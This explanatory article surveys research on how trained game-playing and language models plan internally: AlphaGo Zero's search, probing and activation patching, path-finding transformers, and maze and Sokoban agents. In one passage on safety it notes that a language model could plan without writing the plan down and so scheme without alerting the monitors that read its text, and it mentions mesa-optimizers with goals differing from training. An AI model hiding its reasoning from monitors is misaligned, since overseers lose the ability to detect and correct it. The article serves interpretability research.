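# Reverse engineering how trained game-playing and language models plan

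## What planning inside a network means, and how researchers look for it

A neural network turns an input, such as a board position or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers used in those operations, so nobody writes down the method the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods from a network's internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. A network plans if it chooses a move or a word because of something it has computed about later moves or words. Several research groups have looked for planning in networks that play games or write text, and have tried to describe what they found as an algorithm.

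### A search outside the network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, is known to plan because people wrote its planning program, a Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses two neural networks as it runs. A policy network gives a probability for each possible move, and a value network estimates who will win. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, has a single network with both outputs.

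Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how the search uses that network. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move in a training game. Each simulation starts at the present position and steps down a tree of possible continuations, taking the move with the largest $Q + U$ at every step. $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the program has tried it. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom explored. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates the position once, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program picks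 a move according to the visit counts. It stores the moves, counts and averages in memory, so anyone with the program could print them out.

Silver and colleagues also let the network play alone, always choosing the move it rated most probable. On the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program 5,185, so search added 2,130 points. Even without search, the network came close to the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which scored 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors.

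AlphaGo Zero's training gives some reason to suspect that the network has learned to do part of the search itself. Training adjusts the network until its move probabilities resemble the search's visit counts and its value estimate resembles the result of the game. This favours any internal computation that reaches in one step what the search takes 1,600 simulations to reach. That computation could be an enormous store of patterns or some compact form of looking ahead.

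To find out whether a network itself plans, researchers switch off the outside search and study what the network computes alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. That network by itself reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. Other researchers have studied open copies of AlphaGo Zero.

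### Heuristic, look-ahead and search

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the different ways of choosing a move. Suppose X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. A player who follows the rule "take the centre if it is free, otherwise take a corner" takes a corner and loses. The new O lines up with the centre, so X has to block in the last corner. X then holds three corners with two open lines between them, and O can block only one.

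That rule is a heuristic, meaning it picks an action from features of the present situation without working out what follows. Another player might run through the same moves before touching the board, foresee the two open lines, and reject the corner. This is look-ahead, which means computing future moves or states and letting them affect the present choice. A more thorough player also works through a sequence of moves starting on an edge square, finds that it leads to a draw, compares this with the corner, and chooses the edge. Search is look-ahead that generates several possible continuations, compares them, and discards some. Planning, which includes both look-ahead and search, means choosing present actions because of a represented future state or goal.

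Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a study of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. They define a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network can therefore have a plan without running a search algorithm. Jenner and colleagues also use "search" only for comparing several lines of play.

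A heuristic can produce the same move as a search. A player who has memorised the rule "if you hold the centre and your opponent holds two opposite corners, take an edge" plays correctly in the position above without considering any later position, so the move alone doesn't show whether the player searched. Heuristics can also cover several moves at once. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot rule out such multi-step heuristics in their own network, even though its behaviour strongly suggests search.

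A memorised rule and a search behave differently in positions that training did not cover. On a larger board, the memorised rule fails, but a search still works and improves as it evaluates more plans. Predicting what a network will do in a new situation therefore requires knowing which one it has learned.

Understanding how models plan also matters for safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a language model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a related worry about "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that have learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning and whose goals may differ from the training objective. People may also learn from the models. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that, according to Silver and colleagues,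 were previously unknown, but its games do not show why the network favours them.

### The parts of a network

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's numbers and combines them using its parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are numbers fixed by training. The results, called activations, change with the input. A forward pass is one computation through all the layers, from first to last. AlphaGo Zero's network gives its move probabilities for a position in one pass, and a language model needs one pass for each new piece of text.

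The networks in AlphaGo and its successors are convolutional. Each layer holds a stack of board-sized grids, called channels, with one value for every point on the board. The layer computes each value from the values at and around the same point in the layer below, so information about a stone spreads a little further with each layer. These networks are convenient to study because researchers can overlay a channel on the board. For example, a channel might have large values wherever a group of stones is in danger.

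Language models and the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied are both transformers, which divide their input into tokens. In the chess network each of the 64 squares is a token, while in a language model a token is a word or part of one. For example, one Llama model uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

For each token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

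$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The attention term comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every pair of tokens a head computes a weight, and it copies information from one token to the other in proportion to that weight. In a language model a token can receive information only from itself and from earlier tokens; in the chess network information can travel between any two squares. The other term comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers of each token separately.

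Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual heads and layers. A circuit is a set of these heads and layers, with the connections between them, that together produce a given behaviour. Most explanations of planning in a network describe a circuit or part of one.

### Reading activations

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's techniques into two groups. The first reads internal activations without altering them, which shows what a model represents. The second changes an activation and measures the effect, which shows what the model uses. The logit lens and probes belong to the first group.

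A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix to get a score for every possible output. The logit lens applies the same step to the residual stream at a middle layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20 for the token "Tower".

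The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output stage expects, and often they don't. Information the model relies on may fail to show up, and a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear in later layers. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, accounts for how an activation at a given layer tends to influence the model's later outputs. According to Barez and colleagues, it has been useful for studying multi-step reasoning and planning that the model doesn't write out, though it works well only in a band of middle layers.

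A probe can look for facts that have no single output token. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic recipe, which is to train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. For a chess network it would go like this:

1. Run the network on many positions and save the activations at one layer.
2. Label each position with the fact of interest, for instance the square on which the player's next-but-one move will land.
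3. Leave the network as it is, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved activations.
4. Test the classifier on positions that it has not seen.

High accuracy means that the fact can be read from the network's activations. Even this conclusion needs checking, because a flexible enough probe can work out the answer itself from its input. As a control, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the chess network with random parameters. The probe found the landing square of the player's move after next in 92% of test positions on the real network and in 15% on the random copy. Another control tests how well a probe can learn random labels assigned to the inputs.

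Neither control shows that the network uses the fact. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense on sentences in both tenses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was 82.8% accurate on one of these networks, and 82.9% accurate on a network of the same design trained on ordinary data with mixed tenses. A probe could thus read tense about as well from a network that did not need it.

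Ravichander and colleagues traced much of the effect to the networks' initial word representations, which came from earlier training on other text. A comparable network that started with random word representations scored lower, at about 61% instead of 82%, but still above chance. In a further synthetic test, networks encoded a property that varied randomly with respect to the task.

In work on planning, too, a probe can succeed where changing the activations has little effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and probed the activations at the line break for the word that would end the second line. The probe did well there in the largest model of each of three families. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one of the three models changed its rhyme much. One explanation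 they consider is that the line break only picks up information from the rhyme word just before it, and that later computation doesn't use the information from there.

So a successful probe is a reason to run an experiment on the network, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating it as a source of hypotheses.

### Changing activations

The crudest experiment is ablation, in which researchers remove part of a network, commonly by setting its activations to zero, and see what the network can no longer do. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so this may give later layers inputs they never receive in normal operation. Replacing the activations with their average over many inputs disrupts the network somewhat less.

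Ablation can also understate how much a part matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which normally do little but take over when researchers disable the head that usually does the job. In one study, backup heads made up for about 70% of the performance lost, so an important head seemed less than a third as important as it was.

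Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation with the one that the network computes for a different input. On a board game it takes these steps:

1. Pick a position in which the network finds the right move. This is the clean board.
2. Make a small change, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the right move. This is the altered board.
3. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
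4. Run it on the clean board, but overwrite one activation, say those of one square at one layer, with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Record how far the output has moved, and repeat for other squares and layers.

Suppose the network gives the right move a probability of 60% on the clean board and 10% on the altered one. With the patch in place, the clean board yields 20%. The full gap is 50 percentage points and the patch has produced a drop of 40, so the patched part carries

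$$\frac{60-20}{60-10} = 80\%$$

of the gap. If the probability had stayed at 60%, then whatever distinguishes the two boards would have reached the output by some other route.

The share of the effect that the patch accounts for depends on the scale. Many researchers prefer log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because the parts of a transformer add their contributions on roughly that scale. In log-odds, the clean board scores 0.41, the altered board −2.20 and the patched run −1.39, so the patch accounts for 1.79 of the 2.60 drop, or 69%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the same contribution from one component can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Adding up the shares of several parts also makes little sense, because a part in a late layer already carries what earlier parts fed into it, and the total can exceed 100%.

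The direction of copying also matters. The example copies from the altered run into the clean one, which tests whether a part is necessary for the right move. Copying from the clean run into the altered one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the right move. If a network finds a mating move only when part A detects the attack and part B detects that the king has no escape, spoiling either part ruins the move, but restoring just one of them in the altered run does not bring it back. If A and B can each do the whole job alone, spoiling one has no effect, while restoring either is enough. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss both parts in one of these networks, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

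Patching can only find the parts of a network that handle the difference between two inputs. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the parts that handle the name. It misses the parts that make the answer a country, since that is the same in both runs. Researchers looking for look-ahead must therefore choose the change to the input carefully. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes to each chess position and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's output. They reasoned that a small change with large consequences later in the game should affect look-ahead but have little effect on a shallow heuristic.

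Ordinary patching lets the new activation influence everything after it, while path patching confines the influence to one route. Suppose part A affects the output, and part B, which lies between A and the output, receives information from A. A may work through B, or it may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these two cases. To isolate the route through B, Ma and Rui run the clean input with A's activation replaced and save B's output. In a second run, they leave A alone and insert only the saved output of B. Any change in the second run must have come from A through B.

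Steering means pushing activations in a chosen direction and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. The direction often comes from a probe, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on another. Steering with strength $\alpha$ along direction $v$ changes the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$. Too strong a push disrupts the network. When Taufeeque and colleagues added a fixed amount to their Sokoban player's activations, it began to move at random, so they switched to the smallest change that would make the probe give the desired reading. Barez and colleagues caution that a push may work through a pathway the network does not normally use for the behaviour, so success is evidence of influence but does not explain how the network usually produces it.

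Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can test it as a whole by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The circuit's size also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%. Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, build circuits from more readable units, using auxiliary networks called transcoders, and chart the connections between these units in attribution graphs.

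### What counts as planning in a language model

In a game, the future consists of moves and positions, but it is less clear what a plan would be in a language model. Many earlier studies accepted a probe's ability to predict later words as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this test is too weak, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model does no planning.

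They propose two conditions. A model plans a word, or a concept, only if it has an internal representation of that word which does both of the following:

- It causes the model to produce the word at some later point, at least two tokens ahead. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning.
- It causes the model to produce words in between that make room for the planned one. They call this backward planning, since the model works back from its goal to the words that lead there.

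Their example of a case that fails the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two words later, which would meet the first condition. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without representing which city is the capital. The representation of Austin doesn't influence the word leading up to "Austin", so this doesn't count as planning.

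By comparison, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to choose "an", both conditions hold.

The second condition, that the represented future affects what the network does now, applies to games with little change. It also separates planning from prediction in the noughts and crosses example. A chess network could fail it by representing a likely later move but choosing its current move for unrelated reasons. Neither condition requires comparing alternatives, so a language model can satisfy both by planning a single word, without search.

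### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a network that solves puzzles and to one that writes verse.

1. Does the network represent future moves or words? Probes and lenses can answer this, provided that a control, such as a network with random parameters, does much worse.

2. Does its output depend on them? Only an intervention can show this. In a language model it has to show an effect on the words leading up to the planned one as well as on the planned word itself.

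3. Does it compare alternatives? Good evidence would be signs of two or more continuations for the same input, together with something that decides between them. It is hard to get. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that their Sokoban network represents a plan and acts on it, yet they could not find several plans present at the same time, or any values that would choose among them. Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison in Leela.

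4. Does the explanation hold for all inputs, or only for chosen ones? A patching result covers the kind of input that the researchers patched. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, threw out those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500. They had good reasons, since look-ahead is easiest to detect where a position demands it and where the best line is known. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and in a quiet one its move may come from heuristics alone.

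## Small transformers trained to find paths

Researchers who train a small network themselves can pick a task whose correct algorithm they already know, and can test an explanation on as many inputs as they want to generate. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did this with path-finding in trees. Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, and each node in their trees has at most two children.

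One transformer was trained to write the path from the root of a random binary tree with 16 numbered nodes to a chosen leaf (a node without children). The input lists the 15 edges, each as a parent followed by its child, then the goal leaf, then the root. The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. Memorising can't explain this, because there are $(n+1)!\,C(n)$ labelled binary trees with $n$ edges, where the Catalan number $C(n)$ counts the shapes, which is about $2\times10^{20}$ trees for 15 edges.

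The network cannot write out intermediate steps before it answers. To produce the first node after the root, it has to work out in one forward pass which child leads to the goal.

### Climbing from the goal

Someone who starts at the root faces a choice at every fork, but from the goal there is only one way up. The network works backward:

1. The head in layer 1 copies each edge's parent onto the token of its child, so that one token holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal onto the last token of the input, where the network produces its answer.
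2. The head in layer 2 finds the edge whose child is the goal, and copies that edge's parent to the last token.
3. The head in layer 3 does the same with the parent, and later layers continue up the tree.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the whole procedure backward chaining and the heads that do the climbing "deduction heads". Since layer 1 only prepares the edges, the six-layer model can climb at most five edges.

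Probes support the first step. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a probe that tried to read a whole edge from the child's token scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. For the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter relative of activation patching called causal scrubbing. If the explanation is right, the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal and nothing else of importance. Its output in one tree should then be interchangeable with its output in any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made such swaps for each head and computed

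$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error of the network with swaps, of random guessing, and of the intact network. A result of 100% means that the swap cost nothing. For paths of up to five edges they recovered close to 100%. Ordinary patching would have shown only that the heads matter. The swaps also show what the heads' outputs stand for, because they would have destroyed any other information about the original tree.

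### Paths longer than the network can climb

One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues use as an example has root 9 and goal 11. Two branches leave the root:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The right first move is 1. If layers 2 to 6 all climbed from the goal, the last token would collect 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15. If the path had already reached 15, this would be enough, because the next move would be 0. At the root, it doesn't help, because the chain contains neither 1 nor 7.

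The network climbs further by starting from several nodes at once. It does this with spare tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are commas and tokens whose information layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Each spare token starts at some node and climbs from there, and the last two layers join the resulting path segments. Suppose that in this tree one spare token starts at node 6 and another at node 13.

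| Layer | Last token | Spare token starting at 6 | Spare token starting at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | adds 0, 15, 13 | | |
| 6 | adds 5, 1, 9 | | |

The last token now holds an unbroken path from 11 up to 9, and the node below 9 on it is 1.

The spare tokens come before the goal in the input, and a token in this network receives information only from earlier ones, so the spare tokens' starting nodes cannot depend on the goal. Instead, each position tends to start from a particular node. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. The network therefore computes pieces of path that may be useless.

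A probe could read these pieces from the spare tokens after layer 4, with a score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the spare tokens' activations with those from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a large effect for longer paths, as the explanation predicts.

Even on long paths, the network uses a heuristic as well as the spare tokens. In the last two layers, each edge lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, except that the heads skip edges leading out of the current node. For most nodes with children, the two effects cancel. Leaves elsewhere in the tree get lower scores, and the current node's children get higher scores if they have children of their own. This steers the network away from dead ends one step ahead. The heuristic works fairly well on long paths, which have few forks in these small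 trees, but at the root of the example it would favour 1 and 7 equally.

The explanation is nearly complete for short paths but only partial for long ones, where swaps in the last two layers produced confident wrong answers. It also covers only one edge order, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary look at other orders suggested a similar mechanism with different spare tokens.

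### Graphs with more than one way back

Backward chaining in a tree is look-ahead, but it involves little search because each node has at most one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) uses directed graphs without loops, in which a node can have several parents as well as several children. The network receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

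They measured difficulty by how many steps the network must look ahead. This is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a solver that has followed every wrong branch to its end can choose the right one by elimination.

Performance depended heavily on the training data. Paths in random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps, and a network trained on these graphs was unreliable at longer distances. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a balanced set in which every distance was equally common and simple cues, such as the number of edges at a node, did not reveal the answer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples found paths almost perfectly, including in random graphs.

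Saparov and colleagues propose that this network stores the set of nodes reachable from each node on that node's token. In each layer, a token attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. Along a chain 1 → 2 → 3 → ..., node 1's set could cover two nodes after one layer, four after two and eight after three. The right next step is any neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. This is closer to search than anything found in Brinkmann's tree task, because the network computes where several branches lead and rejects those that miss the goal.

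To check the proposal, they reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

1. Change each attention weight, to zero or to a large value, and keep the ones that affect the answer.
2. For each weight kept, alter the input one node or position at a time to find out which facts about the graph the weight depends on.
3. Link these operations from the first layer to the last, and see whether an unbroken series of merges carries every node on the correct path to the output.

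Across 2,000 test inputs, this procedure found path merging almost every time in the trained networks and did not find it in an untrained one. The evidence is a little weaker than Brinkmann's, because the procedure discards operations that do not fit the pattern, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics. The reconstruction did explain why a network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but failed on anything longer. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, so the sets did not double at every layer.

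### How far a given depth can reach

Depth limits all of these methods, because in each layer a token can collect only information that other tokens already hold. Six layers cover five edges if the model climbs one edge per layer, but would cover 64 nodes if the number of nodes covered doubled at every layer.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact limit on how far apart two nodes can be for a simplified transformer to reliably tell whether they are connected. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge and for each node paired with itself. The power $A^k$ then has a positive entry wherever one node can be reached from another in $k$ steps or fewer. One attention step multiplies three copies of what the previous layer stored, so it can turn $A^k$ into $A^{3k}$. An $L$-layer network can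 therefore handle distances up to $3^L$. Ye and colleagues also proved that, for any choice of non-negative weights, the network fails on some graph with a distance of $3^L+1$. When they trained networks with two and three layers, predictions were reliable only up to distances of 9 and 27, matching the theorem.

A transformer that reads facts in order does worse. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer followed three-step chains perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. The paper's theory predicts that such a model can follow four steps only when the input lists the facts in a favourable order.

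These limits are high for a deep network. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with $d$ layers can decide whether a path exists in any graph of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes, which is 1,024 nodes for 40 layers. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Why larger networks did not learn larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random initialisations for each size. The share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. If each layer doubled the number of nodes covered, eight layers could cover 256 nodes, so a lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failures on graphs with a few dozen.

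Saparov and colleagues then fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and increased the number of parameters. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner but showed no consistent advantage in getting from there to the correct one. Letting the network write out its search one step at a time made the task learnable with three or four layers, but the network still struggled with larger graphs, and adding parameters again did not help. They conclude that standard training will not produce robust search at scale, though they say much larger models might behave differently.

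Ye and colleagues offer one reason why training can go wrong. They trained a two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs to predict which nodes are connected. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but almost always wrong on two separate ten-node chains, even though no distance in them exceeds the limit of 9. Some of the training graphs contained distances beyond the limit. No setting of the weights could solve these graphs by following edges, but the network could reduce its error on them by guessing that two nodes with many edges are connected. This shortcut caused errors on other graphs. When they removed the graphs with distances beyond the limit from the training data, the same architecture learned to follow edges and solved the chains. Adding layers without changing the data had not worked.

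This can't be the whole explanation of what Saparov and colleagues saw, since they had designed their data to make such shortcuts useless. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, point to another feature of the training data, its mixture of easy and hard problems. A network that has learned to look two steps ahead can reach three by repeating the same operation. Xu and colleagues removed this help by training each network on problems of a single depth. Their graphs have several equally long branches leaving one start node, so no local cue shows which branch ends at the goal. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead but failed abruptly at four, and adding layers or heads didn't change that. Where it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path from the goal back to the start, much as in Brinkmann's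 network.

### Networks that solve mazes

A maze is a graph that researchers can draw, so they can easily see how a change to the network affects the route it outputs. Researchers have found what maze-solving networks represent, but not yet how the networks compute a route.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned through rewards to steer a mouse to cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

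About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' values with those from another maze, then checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often steer the mouse to a chosen point by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations there. This didn't work for every point, and moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. These results are good evidence that the network represents a goal that guides its current moves. They don't show whether it works out the route by looking ahead or follows local rules in the direction of the goal.

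Transformers can also read a maze as a list of connections between squares. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reported two correlational findings in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. Probes could reconstruct most of a maze's walls from the activations at the single token just before the path begins, and some attention heads attended to squares one step from the current position.

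In a follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. They found features that each stand for one connection in the maze. They then intervened on these features, and switching on the feature for a connection that did not exist could make the transformer route its path through the wall. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. These results show that the network uses an internal map, but Spies and colleagues did not trace how later layers turn the map into a path.

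### From small networks to language models

Brinkmann's and Saparov's networks show that ordinary training can produce backward chaining and path merging in a transformer, and that researchers can check such an explanation in detail. They don't show whether language models use either method. Brinkmann and colleagues used different tokens for a node as parent and as child, a distinction that ordinary text doesn't make, and they make no claim about large models.

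Even small networks trained on similar tasks can learn different algorithms. The transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025) learned to predict shortest paths by comparing distances between the lists of numbers that represent the graph's edges, rather than by climbing the graph layer by layer.

Xu and colleagues came closest to a test on large models. They gave their branching graphs to language models and allowed no written reasoning. After training on the task, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o learned to look five steps ahead, two more than the tiny transformer. GPT-5.4, which they could only prompt with examples, reached seven. Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. Models trained on five-step problems could also solve longer ones, up to eight steps for GPT-4o, although no model learned six-step problems when trained on them directly.

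The language models' mistakes fit backward chaining that stops too early. On longer problems, 95% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of these models, were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it. The more capable models made fewer mistakes of this kind, and Xu and colleagues suspect that they combine several strategies. The team examined attention only in the small transformer, so the evidence about the language models comes only from their answers.

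## A small network that plays Sokoban

The path-finding transformers learned from correct answers, but a network can also learn to plan from rewards alone. The most detailed account of such a network is of one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares.

The player can push a box but cannot pull it, so some pushes are impossible to undo. To move a box to the right, the player has to stand on the square to its left. A box in a corner can never be moved, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against the outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. Such a push makes the level unsolvable unless the box can still reach a target, perhaps dozens of moves before the player runs out of things to try. Filling the nearest target first can be just as bad, because the box placed there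 may block the way for another.

### The network and its training

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to play such games without any components designed for planning. They used an architecture called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer whose channels (the hidden state) carry over from one moment to the next. DRC(3,3) has three of these layers, each with 32 channels, and runs the whole stack three times per move.

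Each of these runs is called a tick. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move with only three sets of parameters. After the third tick, a multilayer perceptron turns the last layer's channels into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released a copy with 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in that final perceptron. Its 900,000 training levels each had four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 grid. The network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. Over 2 billion steps, training made moves more likely when they led to more reward than the network had estimated. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the network never received the rules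 as a program, could not try out a move before making it, and was not paired with a search algorithm. Researchers call this model-free training.

The design did better than networks built specifically to plan. After a billion steps, Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a network with a built-in component that simulates future moves solved 84%.

### Behaviour that resembles planning

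Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. DRC(3,3) did all three. With up to seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, against 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. When both were trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap in performance between training levels and new levels was 6.5% for the larger network and 33.5% for the smaller.

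To test the effect of thinking time, they made the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept computing. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this with their copy and found that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels.

Extra thinking steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where pushing a box onto a target early interferes with later moves. On levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it ran without them.

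The network also takes extra time to compute without being forced to. The agent sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when a plan is most valuable, and six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of those early ones. When they replaced each cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves for the next 30 steps or more in at least 60% of cases, so the walking had mostly given the network more time to compute. However, a probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, so the network probably doesn't represent that it is pausing.

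All of this is consistent with search, but also with a heuristic that needs several ticks to spread information across the board, so the next step was to look at the activations.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each fact could take five values, the four directions and "never". These labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so a probe that succeeds is decoding a prediction.

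Each probe had just 160 parameters and used only the 32 activations at one square. The probes did far better than ones trained on the raw picture of the board. Their outputs, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels the arrows first traced an obvious route, then switched to a longer one that worked, or led a box to a different target. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks. Bush and colleagues say the agent's planning resembles a parallel search from both ends.

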